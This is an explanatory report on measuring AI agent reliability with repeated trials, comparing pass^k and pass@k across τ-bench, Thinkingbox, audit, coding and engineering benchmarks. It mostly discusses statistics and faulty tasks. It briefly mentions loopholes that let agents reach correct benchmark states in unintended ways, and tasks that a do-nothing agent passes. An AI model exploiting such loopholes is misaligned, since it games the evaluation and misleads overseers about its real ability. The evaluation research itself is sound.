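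These statistical models can also separate the two kinds of 80% system. NIST's summary compares two groups of questions from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, one about simple tables of data and the other about whether logical arguments are valid. A set of language models averaged roughly 83% on both. The language models gave more consistent results on each table question, and the table questions varied more in difficulty. Since pass^2 equals the square of average accuracy plus the variance of p across questions, pass^2 should be higher for the table questions. The comparison combines several language models, so it may not hold for each one.

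### Starting from a prior

Bayesian methods avoid the extreme estimates that come from few trials. They start with a prior, which is a probability distribution for the success rate p before any trials, and update it with the results. With a uniform prior, where every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, 20 successes in 20 trials imply a 51% chance that the next 20 trials will all succeed. After 19 successes in 20, the chance is 26%, between the unbiased estimate of 0 and the plug-in estimate of 36%.

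The estimate depends heavily on the prior, though. Suppose the evaluator knows from other tasks that the agent's success probabilities follow Beta(8, 2), one of the two beta distributions with an average of 0.8 from the previous section. After the same clean record, the chance of 20 more successes is then only 35%. Under Beta(0.8, 0.2), where many tasks have p close to 1, it is 87%. An agent's results on other tasks are a sensible basis for the prior only if the new task resembles them.

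In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) propose replacing pass@k with Bayesian estimates of average success. They tested eleven language models on four sets of competition mathematics problems, with 80 trials per problem, and measured how many trials it took for each method's ranking of the models to settle into the ranking from all 80. The Bayesian ranking took about 44 trials on average for problems from HMMT 2025, compared with about 70 for pass@k, and 27 compared with 49 for BrUMO 2025. On the other two sets, the pass@k rankings often did not settle at all.

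The experiment by Hariri and colleagues shows that pass@k is an inefficient way to find out which model has the best average accuracy. It is weaker evidence for Bayesian methods, and against pass@k, than it seems. They prove that with a uniform prior their ranking is identical to the ranking by average accuracy, so an ordinary average would have settled just as quickly. The 80-trial ranking they used as the standard was also based on average accuracy. A metric that measures something else can disagree with that ranking for good reasons, as when agent A leads on average and agent B leads on pass^8.

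The case for Bayesian error bars is stronger. Hariri and colleagues cite other researchers' finding that the usual normal approximation often understates uncertainty on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions, and can shrink the error bar to zero. Bayesian intervals are wider than zero even after a perfect score. The intervals Hariri and colleagues calculate cover only random variation between trials on the given questions, so they describe what NIST calls benchmark accuracy.

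### Steady scores, changing tasks

The gap of a few points that Bjarnason and colleagues found between an agent's best and worst runs can obscure small differences between agents. Devstral-2, an openly available coding model, scored between 61.8% and 65.0% in ten runs with one harness. Across the twelve combinations they tested, the standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, and setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce it. With a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, they calculate that an evaluator needs nine runs of each agent for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points at the usual 5% significance level, and 36 runs for a difference of 1 point. Every run used the same 500 tasks, so this many runs can show which agent is better on those tasks, but the other agent might be better on different ones.

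An overall score can vary little between runs even when results on individual tasks vary a lot. In five trials of a typical task from the benchmark, Devstral-2 had a 76.2% chance of succeeding at least once but only a 49.1% chance of succeeding every time. Five trials would therefore give a mixture of passes and failures on more than a quarter of tasks.

LayerLens reports that between its two runs on 500 coding tasks, which scored 70.6% and 72.8%, 21 tasks changed from pass to fail and 32 from fail to pass. More than one task in ten changed, but most of the changes cancelled out, leaving a net gain of 11 tasks, or 2.2 points. If 53 tasks change and each is equally likely to go either way, the gains and losses typically differ by only about seven tasks, the square root of 53. On a benchmark ten times as large, with the same share of changes, the difference would typically be about 23 tasks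 in 5,000, or half a point, so the score would be steadier even though the agent was no more dependable. LayerLens sells evaluation software and has an interest in repeated testing. It acknowledges that timed-out requests or unreliable tests may have caused some of the changes.

The pattern appears at least as early as *SWE-agent* (2024), a paper on an early coding agent. Six runs of its main configuration scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, but the agent solved 32.7% of the tasks in at least one run. The paper reports a pass@2 of 23.9%. Since pass^2 and pass@2 always add up to twice the average accuracy, pass^2 was about 12%. If the agent solved a task in one run, it therefore had only about a two-in-three chance of solving it in another.

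Scores can vary even more between runs when tasks give partial credit. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, one model's score on a single task ranged from 0 to 0.679 over three runs. The paper rules out the environment as the cause because the software started from the same state each time.

None of these figures includes the effect of changing the test's setup. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports an analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, which found that a different harness could change a model's score on the same coding benchmark by up to 15 points. On a science test, the model GLM-4.6 scored around 80% through some online providers and below 40% through others. Running one setup ten times would not reveal these differences, because every run would use the same harness and provider. The error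 bar from repeated runs therefore applies only to that setup, and a company that uses a different one has to measure its own.

### When the grader makes mistakes

Occasional grading errors have little effect on average accuracy but a large effect on pass^k. If a grader wrongly fails 1% of correct trials at random, an agent that never makes a mistake will have an expected average accuracy of 99%, but an expected pass^8 of 92% and an expected pass^20 of 82%. Requests that time out have the same effect if the test counts them as the agent's failures.

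When a grader fails correct trials, random errors lower pass^k more than errors tied to particular tasks. If the grader fails every correct trial on 1% of tasks because their answer keys are wrong, a perfect agent scores 99% at every k, whereas with random errors its score keeps falling as k grows. Wrong passes matter more for pass@k. An agent that can't solve any task would reach a pass@100 of 63% if the grader accepted 1% of failed trials at random.

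Grading errors can distort other measures of reliability too. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that removing customer-service tasks with known grading errors from *τ-bench* improved predictability scores for almost every agent. Those scores measure how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results, so an agent that is confident in a correct answer loses points when the answer key is wrong. The comment also recommends repeated runs as a basic requirement for evaluations.

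With the same 1% grading error rate, a perfect agent would have only a 5% chance of completing 299 trials without a recorded failure, and would average three failures. A reviewer can read that many transcripts and correct the wrong verdicts. The reviewer should also check a sample of the passes, because correcting only the failures can raise the agent's score but never lower it.

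## Repeated trials of customer-service agents in τ-bench

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in June 2024 with results from τ-bench, which simulates an online shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. Later versions added a phone company and a bank. The results show how much real agents' performance differs from a calculation that assumes every task is equally hard. But many of the original tasks turned out to be faulty, and some faults distort pass^k much more than average accuracy.

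### How a trial works

The shop's database contains 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders at the start of every trial. The agent gets tools for looking up and changing records, and a written policy that explains the shop's procedures and which requests to refuse. The simulated customer's hidden instructions describe who the customer is, what they want and what they will accept if that is impossible. At each turn the agent either writes to the customer or uses a tool, with a limit of 30 actions.

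At the end of each trial, a program compares the database with the one that the correct changes would have produced. It also searches the agent's messages for facts the customer needed, such as the amount of a refund. The trial passes only if both are right, so an agent that makes four of five requested changes fails. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a pass does not guarantee good service. An agent could change an order without asking permission and still pass.

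In a simplified example of a shop task, a customer wants to return one item from a delivered order and exchange another. The policy allows only one return or exchange per order, and the simulated customer has hidden instructions to choose whichever saves more money if doing both isn't allowed. The agent has to look up the order, explain the restriction, work out the amounts, and process the return once the customer chooses it.

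Suppose in one trial the customer's opening message mentions both the exchange and the return. The agent notices the conflict, explains it and passes. In another trial the customer opens with the exchange alone. The agent processes it immediately, and when the customer brings up the return in the next message, the order can't be changed again. The database is wrong and the trial fails. An agent that always asked whether the customer wanted any other changes to the order before processing the first one would pass both times.

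Yao and colleagues ran the agents at temperature 0 and the simulated customer, a version of GPT-4, at temperature 1, so the customer varied more than the agent. Pass^k on τ-bench therefore reflects both how well an agent handles different conversations about the same request and any randomness in the agent itself.

### GPT-4o in 2024

The best agent in the original tests used GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model. It succeeded in 61.2% of single trials in the shop and 35.2% at the airline. Its pass^8 in the shop was below 25%, meaning it succeeded in all eight trials on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. That is much lower than a casual reader might expect from the 61.2% average, but about ten times the 2% that would result if every task were equally hard and the trials were independent.

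Yao and colleagues later published another set of results alongside the code. In it, GPT-4o's airline scores for k from 1 to 4 are 42.0%, 27.3%, 22.0% and 20.0%. With four trials on each of the 50 tasks, only one combination of results produces those four scores.

| Successes in four trials | Tasks, worked out from GPT-4o's scores | Tasks expected if p were 0.42 on every task |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 1.6 |
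| 3 | 4 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 10 | 17.8 |
| 1 | 12 | 16.4 |
| 0 | 14 | 5.7 |

The agent succeeded at least once on 36 tasks and every time on 10. In the table, consistent success and consistent failure are both more common than they would be if every task were equally difficult, but on 26 tasks, more than half the test, the agent sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. A company therefore could not have made this agent dependable just by giving people the tasks it always failed.

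In the same results, two versions of the GPT-4o agent switch ranks as k increases. One version wrote out its reasoning before each action, and the other did not. The version without written reasoning had a higher pass^1 (36.5% versus 32.5%) but a lower pass^4 (14% versus 16%). With 50 tasks, the pass^4 difference is a single task, so it could easily be due to chance.

### A customer who can also act

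In the original benchmark, only the agent could change anything, which suits retail better than technical support. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a phone company whose simulated customers have their own tools. A customer can check the signal or turn off airplane mode on a simulated phone, and the agent has to talk them through it. When the benchmark was released, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 49% of single trials on these tasks and GPT-4.1 in 34%. Scores were about 20 percentage points higher when the agent could operate the phone itself, so much of the difficulty lay in guiding the customer.

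The new tasks also have a more reliable answer key. Barres and colleagues built them from small, separate faults. Each fault has one function that creates it, actions that repair it and a check that it is gone. A program combined the faults into 2,285 possible tasks, from which the researchers selected 114. For every task, the program confirmed that the full set of repairs solves the problem and that every repair is needed. Their summary of the earlier benchmark loosely defines pass^k as the fraction of k runs that succeed, which is average accuracy.

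### Scores in 2026

Average scores on the older tasks have risen a lot. Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026), in *J-tau*, a Japanese version of the benchmark, also ran recent models on the English tasks, three times each. Under their stricter scoring, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 87% on the airline tasks, 81% on the shop tasks and 85% on the phone-company tasks. GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, reached 98% on the phone-company tasks, for which the best score was 49% when they were launched.

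If GLM-5.2's true average on the phone tasks is 98.2%, its pass^8 must be at least 86%, so its results can't be very inconsistent. An average of 81% allows much more inconsistency. Yano and colleagues ran each task three times, which is enough to calculate pass^3, but they report only the mean and its standard deviation across the three runs.

Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, maintains the benchmark. In a post from around the time of Claude 3.7, Sierra wrote that Anthropic's model cards, the documents published with its models, discussed pass^k. Sierra's more recent figures for the older tasks are single-trial averages. *τ-voice* compares voice agents with text agents, which have a pass@1 of about 85%. The best voice agent's score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, but these figures don't show how often it would succeed twice with the same caller.

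Repeated-trial scores do exist for the bank, which Sierra added in March 2026 as part of τ³-bench, along with voice tests and corrected versions of older tasks. The bank's agent must search 698 documents for the relevant rules, and sometimes for tools it hasn't been told about. According to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, the average task requires information from about 19 documents. At launch, GPT-5.2 had a pass^1 of 25.5% and a pass^4 of 9.3%. By May, GPT-5.5 had reached 37.4% and 20.6%.

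If the bank's 97 tasks were equally hard, the two pass^4 scores would be 0.4% and 2.0%. Dividing pass^4 by pass^1 gives the chance that an agent that has just succeeded at a task will succeed at it three more times in a row. This rose from 36% for GPT-5.2 to 55% for GPT-5.5, so the newer model succeeded more often and was more likely to repeat its successes, but it still completed only about 20 of the 97 tasks every time. These scores stop at k = 4, while the original headline result used k = 8, so GPT-5.5's fall from 37.4% to 20.6% can't be compared directly with GPT-4o's fall from 61.2% to below 25%.

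### Faulty tasks and tasks that pass by themselves

Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a public table of agents' results, lists known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Some answer keys contain the wrong passenger details, others require the agent to cancel a flight against the policy, and some tasks refer to dates that have already passed. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives results for the other 26. The best average accuracy is 58.8% on the full set and 83.1% on the clean one.

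Faults on this scale may have limited the scores of better models. On an older leaderboard, Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline*, models released between February and August 2025 cluster between 48% and 56%, and GPT-5 scores below the earlier o4-mini. But agents can still pass some trials on faulty tasks. An agent that averaged 58.8% over all 50 tasks, and at most 83.1% on the sound ones, must have passed at least about a third of its trials on the faulty ones.

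Yano and colleagues describe a fault that produces such mixed results. A customer has several payment cards, and the hidden instructions don't specify which one to use, so the agent has to pick one and passes only if its choice matches the answer key. With two cards, an otherwise perfect agent would score 50% on this task under pass^1 but only 0.4% under pass^8. The agent looks inconsistent because neither it nor the simulated customer was told which card was correct.

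Other tasks are too easy to pass. Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that an agent that does nothing scores well on some tasks. This can happen because τ-bench checks the final state of the database. If the policy forbids what the customer wants, the database should stay unchanged, so an agent that never replies passes. Such tasks can still be useful for catching agents that give in to a persistent customer, but they can't distinguish a justified refusal from a breakdown unless the agent also has to explain itself.

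The following table shows how different faults affect an imaginary agent that would succeed with probability 0.8 on every task of a sound benchmark.

| Fault in the test | pass^1 | pass^4 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 41% | 17% |
| The answer key is wrong on a tenth of tasks | 72% | 37% | 15% |
| A tenth of tasks also depend on a coin toss | 76% | 37% | 15% |
| A tenth of tasks pass whatever the agent does | 82% | 47% | 25% |
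| The simulated customer ruins a tenth of trials at random | 72% | 27% | 7% |

Tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing hardly change average accuracy, but they raise pass^8 by half, contributing 10 of its 25 points. This is because they are the only tasks on which the score doesn't fall as k grows. Running a do-nothing agent on the same test would be a way to count them. Random mistakes by the simulated customer lower pass^8 the most, and random grading errors have a similar effect.

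### When the simulated customer gets it wrong

The case in the last row of the table is plausible. A language model playing a customer can forget a preference, add up prices wrongly, make a new request or end the conversation too early. Barres and colleagues read 100 airline and 50 shop conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both customer and agent. They found at least one customer error in 47% of the airline conversations and 40% of the shop ones. Most of these errors did no harm, but 13% of the airline conversations and 12% of the shop ones contained an error serious enough to affect the outcome.

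If serious errors ruined 12% of trials at random, a perfect agent would have a pass^1 of 88% and a pass^8 of only 36%. Reviewing single conversations can't show whether the errors are random or recur on the same tasks. Barres and colleagues found serious errors in 6% of conversations at the phone company, where the simulated customer can only report what the simulated phone shows. On the same assumption, a perfect agent's pass^8 there would be 61%.

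The problem persists with newer models. In the Japanese shop, Yano and colleagues ran GLM-5.2 as the agent for 342 trials and had another language model identify the cause of each failure. It attributed 36 failures to the simulated customer, 23 to the agent and four to the test itself. If the judging model is roughly right, the agent did not cause most of its recorded failures. But that model could be wrong, and the researchers think their simulated customers follow instructions less faithfully in Japanese than in English.

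If the simulated customer changes its request, τ-bench still checks for the original outcome, so an agent that does what the customer asks would fail the trial. Real customers also forget things and change their minds, but one who changes their mind wants the new outcome. Evaluators can screen out and rerun conversations with customer errors, although that may also remove the most difficult conversations, where an agent's consistency often matters most.

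### Trials that disappear from the score

Yano and colleagues also found a flaw in how the benchmark's software calculates scores. When an agent returned an empty message or a badly formed tool request, the software treated this as a technical problem and retried up to three times. If the error persisted, it dropped the trial from the score. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, ended half of its 150 airline trials with empty messages and still scored 93.3%. When the researchers counted such errors as failures, its score was 28.7%.

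The flaw made little difference for the strongest models. GPT-5.6 Sol's airline score was 85.3% with the original scoring and 87.3% with the stricter scoring, which could be ordinary variation between runs. But for an agent that often returns nothing, dropped trials can make pass^k meaningless. If it succeeds in 80% of trials and sends an empty message in the rest, its true pass^4 is 41%, but every trial left in the record is a success. An empty message is also a failure for the customer, whatever caused it. Only errors from outside the system under test, such as a broken connection to the simulated customer, are good reasons to discard a trial.

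### What the corrections changed

The corrections in τ³-bench drew on an audit by Amazon and on suggestions from other users, including Anthropic. The maintainers repaired 27 airline and 26 shop tasks. They rewrote answer keys that contradicted the policy, added missing preferences and closed loopholes that had let agents reach the right database state in unintended ways. For the models they retested, average accuracy rose by about 14 to 20 points on the airline tasks. On the shop tasks, the change ranged from a small fall to a gain of about 5.5 points.

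These changes in average accuracy don't determine how much pass^k changed. If a task's old answer key was impossible to match and an agent always succeeds with the corrected one, its pass^k on that task rises from 0 to 100% at every k. If the agent previously had to choose between two payment cards and picked the right one half the time, the same correction raises its pass^1 from 50% to 100% and its pass^8 from 0.4% to 100%. If the agent solves a formerly impossible task only 80% of the time after the correction, its pass^8 on that task rises from 0 to 17%. To compare GPT-4o's pass^8 with a new model's, an evaluator would have to run both models on the corrected tasks with the same simulated customer.

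Some faults remained after the earlier revisions. Yano and colleagues judged about 10% of the airline and shop tasks invalid and repaired them in the Japanese version. GPT-5.6 Sol's average on six of these airline tasks rose from 27.8% in the unrepaired English version to 77.8% in the repaired Japanese version. The change of language is unlikely to explain the gain, because the model scored lower in Japanese (85.4%) than in English (95.1%) on the 41 airline tasks that needed no repair. The researchers used only one model, GLM-5.2, to test whether tasks were solvable, and they warn that a few invalid tasks may remain.

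## Repeated trials of business, coding and personal-assistant agents

Most τ-bench scores cover no more than four trials per task, so they don't show how much further an agent's score would fall with more. In 2026 several research groups ran repeated trials on other work, including office support, financial auditing, programming and industrial statistics, and one group ran every task 20 times. Because tasks vary in difficulty, the agents succeeded every time on many more tasks than one would expect from their averages alone. But even when two agents had almost the same average, one could succeed every time on several times as many tasks as the other.

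### Business requests, 20 trials each

Researchers at Microsoft and four universities built Thinkingbox, the test environment described in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. Its 507 tasks are requests to five fictional organisations: an online shop, a hotel group, a car insurer, and the internal help desks of a bank and a consulting firm. A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, plays the customer or employee. Each task's opening message is fixed, but the rest of the conversation varies. The agent has a written policy and tools for reading and changing records. Afterwards, a program compares the database with the one correct final state, so a trial fails if the agent creates a duplicate ticket or changes somebody else's record. On 30 tasks, a language model also checks the agent's last message.

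The researchers ran 18 models, each for 10,140 trials. The table gives the results for eight of them.

| Model | Average accuracy | Tasks never solved | Tasks solved 1 to 19 times | Tasks solved all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 106 | 160 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 45 | 334 | 128 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 67 | 358 | 82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 58 | 347 | 102 |
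| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 147 | 129 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 31 | 408 | 68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 77 | 386 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 222 | 215 | 70 |

Opus 5, which has the highest average, solved 241 tasks in all 20 trials. If every task were equally hard, its expected pass^20 would be 0.03%, or about a seventh of one task. None of these models would then be likely to solve even one task all 20 times.

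GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3, an openly available model from Moonshot AI, have averages within a point of each other. Astra solved 231 tasks in every trial, compared with 68 for Kimi-K3. Astra never solved 147 tasks, while Kimi-K3 never solved 31. Kimi-K3 therefore has the highest pass@20 of any model, with 93.9% of tasks solved at least once. About 70% of Astra's failed trials were on tasks it never solved, compared with 14% for Kimi-K3, so giving those tasks to people would prevent most of Astra's failures but few of Kimi-K3's.

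The order of the models changes when they are ranked by consistent success. Astra is fifth on average accuracy and second on pass^20. GPT-5.4 averages seven points more than Astra but has 103 fewer clean records. This reversal is too large to put down to luck, since the paper's 95% intervals for pass^20 run from 43% to 51% for Astra and from 27% to 35% for GPT-5.4. Astra and Opus 5 have nearly identical intervals, so the test can't tell which of them is more dependable. Opus 4.6 has slightly more clean records than Kimi-K3 despite a far lower average. (A chart in the same paper implies an average nearer 38% for Opus 4.6, which is still well below Kimi-K3's 57%.)

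Most of the paper's pass^20 values are higher than these counts imply because the researchers used the plug-in estimate, which gives partial credit for tasks a model solved in nearly every trial. The paper reports 11.75% for GPT-5.2, but the model solved only 44 of the 507 tasks (8.7%) in all 20 trials. The researchers preferred the plug-in estimate because the unbiased one gives zero to any task with fewer than k successes, so it barely distinguishes the weaker models from one another.

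Opus 5 seems to be an exception. Its printed pass^20 of 47.53% matches 241 divided by 507. A plug-in estimate would almost certainly have been higher, because the model also had mixed results on 160 tasks, where it succeeded about 60% of the time on average. The column therefore probably mixes two formulas, so the counts are a safer basis for comparison.

Most of the models ran at medium reasoning effort, which limits how much a model works through a problem before acting, with each response capped at 4,096 tokens. Higher limits might change any of the rankings.

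### Failures that look finished

The Thinkingbox researchers used a program to sort the failed trials into four kinds. It checked for each kind in the order given here and assigned the trial to the first that applied. On average across models, 80% of failed trials had a tool problem, meaning a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful search from which the agent did not recover. In another 3% the agent never made the required change, in 7% it ended the conversation with something unresolved, and in 10% it changed records but left them in the wrong state. The 80% doesn't mean that tool problems caused four-fifths of the failures, because a trial with an unrecovered tool error counts as a tool problem even if the agent also updated the wrong record.

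In one failed trial, a recently promoted bank employee asked for permission to edit data in an internal application. The agent read the policy, which required a new access request for a change of access level. It confirmed the employee's role and found that he had read-only access. It then tried to grant the higher level directly, and the tool returned an error because he already had access to the application. The agent did not recover from the error, although it had read the correct procedure.

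Most failures would have been hard for the customer to notice. Among 79,853 failed trials by 12 models, 81% included a change to the records and ended normally. In 67%, the last tool response also contained no error. Kimi-K3's pass@20 of 93.9% is therefore less useful than it sounds, because a customer who can't see that an attempt failed has no reason to ask for another. Extra attempts can also do damage, since 43% of the failures left unintended changes in the database.

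The simulated customers were easier to deal with than many real ones. Their instructions were to be patient, keep to one goal, and use only facts from a prepared list. They didn't misremember an order number or change their minds, so 20 successes in a row show that an agent can handle 20 cooperative versions of the same conversation. On 477 tasks, the test also doesn't check what the agent finally tells the customer. An agent would pass if it issued the right refund but then told the customer it had refused one.

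The simulated customers did not always follow their instructions. Two judging models checked 19,390 of their replies and flagged 6.3% for unsupported or contradictory claims. Human reviewers checked 60 of the flagged replies and agreed with about half of the flags. The flagged share ranged from 0.4% in conversations with Qwen3.6-27B to 23.9% with GPT-5.2, so faulty replies may have prevented more clean records for some agents than for others. The audit did not measure how many trials the faulty replies ruined, but if the simulated customer spoiled 3% of trials at random, a perfect agent would have a pass^20 of 54%.

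The researchers modelled the tasks on confidential support cases from real organisations and replaced all the records with invented ones. They don't claim that the mix of tasks represents office work in general. They also left out any request with more than one defensible outcome. An employer's own requests could be easier or harder, and some would have no single right answer.

### Two auditors with the same average

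*FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on work that audit firms usually give to junior staff. Each agent received the financial records of an invented company, 179 files on average, and a spreadsheet to complete. For example, it might have to trace recorded sales to invoices and shipping documents and note whether the evidence supported the company's figures. Licensed auditors prepared or reviewed the reference answers and checked the grading criteria. Each spreadsheet had about ten criteria, and a trial passed only if the spreadsheet met all of them. Eleven models each attempted 45 tasks eight times.

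The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 69% of single trials and passed all eight trials on 20 of the 45 tasks, a pass^8 of 44%. If the tasks had all been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been about 5%. Further down the ranking, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 had almost the same average pass rate but very different pass^8 scores.

| Model | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^4 | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
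| GPT-6 Astra | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.76 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.44 |

GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 had similar average accuracy and the same pass@8, since each solved 26 tasks at least once and never solved the other 19. GLM-5.2 passed seven tasks on all eight trials and succeeded in about a third of trials on the other 19 it could solve. Kimi K3 passed no task on all eight trials and succeeded in about half of its trials across its 26 tasks. An audit firm might let GLM-5.2 draft spreadsheets that closely resemble the seven it always got right, with light checking, but it would have to check all of Kimi K3's work carefully.

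Several things make the contrast less clear-cut. If both agents were equally likely to be the one with a clean record on any given task, the same agent would get all seven about once in 64 times, and this is a striking pair chosen from eleven models. Kimi K3's pass^7 rounds to 0.01, which means that it missed a clean record by only one trial in eight on at least two tasks. GLM-5.2 also ran at high reasoning effort while Kimi K3 ran at medium, so the contrast may not hold at equal effort.

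Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest average of the eleven models, 28%, but its eight clean records tied it for third place on pass^8 with Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which averaged 47% and 44%. Its clean records include every task of one type, in which the auditor checks that a company's list of accounting entries is complete. The eleven agents passed 95% of trials on that type and only 4% on spreadsheets about money owed by customers. A firm could therefore anticipate much of the unevenness that raises pass^8 from the type of task, which would help it decide what to hand over.

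GPT-6 Astra had few tasks with mixed results in Thinkingbox, but here it solved 34 of the 45 tasks at least once and only six every time. Both experiments ran it at medium reasoning effort, so a model's consistency on one kind of work may be a poor guide to its consistency on another. Higher reasoning effort raised Astra's average on the audit tasks from 44% to 71%, but Huang and colleagues report only averages for those runs, so it is unclear whether the extra successes were repeatable.

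The grading checks only selected cells and conclusions, and the researchers warn that a spreadsheet that passes may still contain errors elsewhere. A language model graded the answers that a program could not locate reliably. The invented records contained some mistakes, so the criteria avoid the parts of the spreadsheets that those mistakes affect. The agents in this test could not ask the client about such problems, as staff would have to in a real audit.

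### Programming beyond fixing bugs

Much research on coding agents tests whether they can fix a reported fault. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tested other parts of a programmer's job with 284 tasks from 18 open-source projects. Agents had to explain how a program behaves, write tests for it, or reorganise its code without changing what it does. Each agent attempted every task three times.

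| Agent | pass^1 | pass^3 | pass^3 if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with Codex | 43.5% | 29.2% | 8.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with a minimal harness | 38.0% | 28.9% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Code | 34.9% | 22.9% | 4.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Claude Code | 31.6% | 14.4% | 3.2% |

Codex, OpenAI's own harness, raised GPT-5.4's average by 5.5 points over a minimal harness that offers only a command line, but it raised pass^3 by only 0.3 points, or one task. Most of the extra successes were therefore ones the agent couldn't repeat three times in a row. The gap between Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 also depends on the measure, with averages three points apart but pass^3 scores more than eight points apart.

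Raghavendra and colleagues report average accuracy with error bars of about three points either way. They calculated these as if all 852 trials of an agent were independent, so they understate the uncertainty about the agent's accuracy on similar tasks outside the test.

The grading in these trials is unusually demanding. When an agent reorganises code, the project's existing tests show whether the program still works, and every model would pass 60% to 80% of these tasks if graded by those tests alone. A language model also checks for leftover code, duplicated logic and other faults that a human reviewer would reject, which lowers the scores considerably. However, each result then depends on many separate judgements, any of which can be wrong. If an answer has to satisfy ten criteria and the judging model wrongly rejects 1% of satisfied criteria at random, a perfect answer fails about one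 time in ten, and a perfect agent's pass^3 is 74%. The researchers checked their judging model's reliability, but a low pass^3 can still partly reflect inconsistent judging.

### When agents check their own work

Scientific programming can be tested more objectively because its output is a set of numbers. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, gave models 17 coding tasks in finite element analysis, which calculates how a structure bends or vibrates by dividing it into small pieces. Each task had five trials. A program compared each solution's results with those of a correct solution. In one setting the model wrote its code in a single response, while in others it could run the code and revise it before submitting.

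With a single response, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest average, 87.1%, and a pass^3 of 79.4%. If every task had been equally hard, its pass^3 would have been 66%. The drop from average to pass^3 is smaller than in the other experiments, partly because there is less room for inconsistency when the average is close to 100%.

Letting a model run its code usually helped, but it didn't always improve consistency. With a simple harness, Claude Opus 5's chance of solving a problem at least once in three attempts (pass@3) rose from 90.6% to 96.5%, and its chance of solving it in all three (pass^3) rose from 65.9% to 77.1%. GPT-5.6 Luna's pass@3 rose from 70.6% to 80.6%, but its pass^3 stayed at about 38%. A harness can also make a model fail at a problem it otherwise solves reliably. Kimi K3 solved one fracture problem in all five single-response trials, but with a larger harness called OpenHands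 it used up its token allowance in all five trials and submitted nothing.

Hamdi and colleagues then examined 249 agent runs that ended with a wrong solution. In most of them, the agent had tested its code on too few cases or had checked only general properties, such as whether a matrix was symmetric. In 28.5% of the runs, the tests contained the same error as the code. For example, Kimi K3 misinterpreted one material parameter and calculated the expected results from the same misinterpretation, so its wrong code passed its own tests and would have passed them again if they were rerun.

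The researchers therefore had GPT-6 Astra write the code and Claude Fable 5.1 test it. The tester saw the task description and could run the program but not read the code. This pair reached a pass^3 of 88.8%, the highest in the study. It solved 15 of the 17 tasks in all five trials, and its six failures in 85 trials were on the other two. The published scores imply that it solved one of those tasks three times and the other once.

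This is promising evidence for independent checking, but the comparison does not isolate its effect. The pair combined two strong models and cost $65.72 to run, compared with $38.54 for Opus 5 with the simple harness, and the researchers designed the pair after studying failures on the same tasks. The 17 tasks also include several versions of some problems, so they cover about eleven different ones. With so few tasks, one task changing from never solved to always solved moves pass^3 by six points.

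### The limits of three trials

The next table compares measured scores from these four experiments with the scores predicted from average accuracy alone. For the 20-trial test, it uses the share of tasks solved in all 20 trials instead of the paper's plug-in estimate.

| Test and agent | Trials that must all succeed | Average accuracy | Prediction if all tasks were equally hard | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
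| *One Success Isn't Reliability*, GPT-6 Astra | 20 | 58.3% | under 0.01% | 45.6% |
| *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Kimi-K3 | 20 | 57.4% | under 0.01% | 13.4% |
| Huang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 | 69.2% | 5.2% | 44.4% |
| Raghavendra and colleagues, GPT-5.4 with Codex | 3 | 43.5% | 8.2% | 29.2% |
| Raghavendra and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code | 3 | 41.9% | 7.4% | 29.2% |
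| Hamdi and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 | 3 | 87.1% | 66.1% | 79.4% |

Every measured score is above the prediction. The gap is widest for 20 trials, but the prediction there is nearly zero for any agent with an average near 60%, so beating it is not much of an achievement. Kimi-K3 scores thousands of times higher than predicted and still fails at least occasionally on 87% of the tasks.

Three trials give only a rough estimate of an agent's reliability. An agent that passes a task three times out of three could have a true success rate as low as 37%, by the same 95% bound that gives 86% for 20 successes in 20 trials. Rankings based on three trials can also change as more trials are run. On the audit tasks, GPT-5.6 Terra led GLM-5.2 by 0.21 to 0.18 on pass^3, but the two were level at k = 4, and GLM-5.2 led by 0.16 to 0.07 at k = 8.

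### A decision that goes wrong every time

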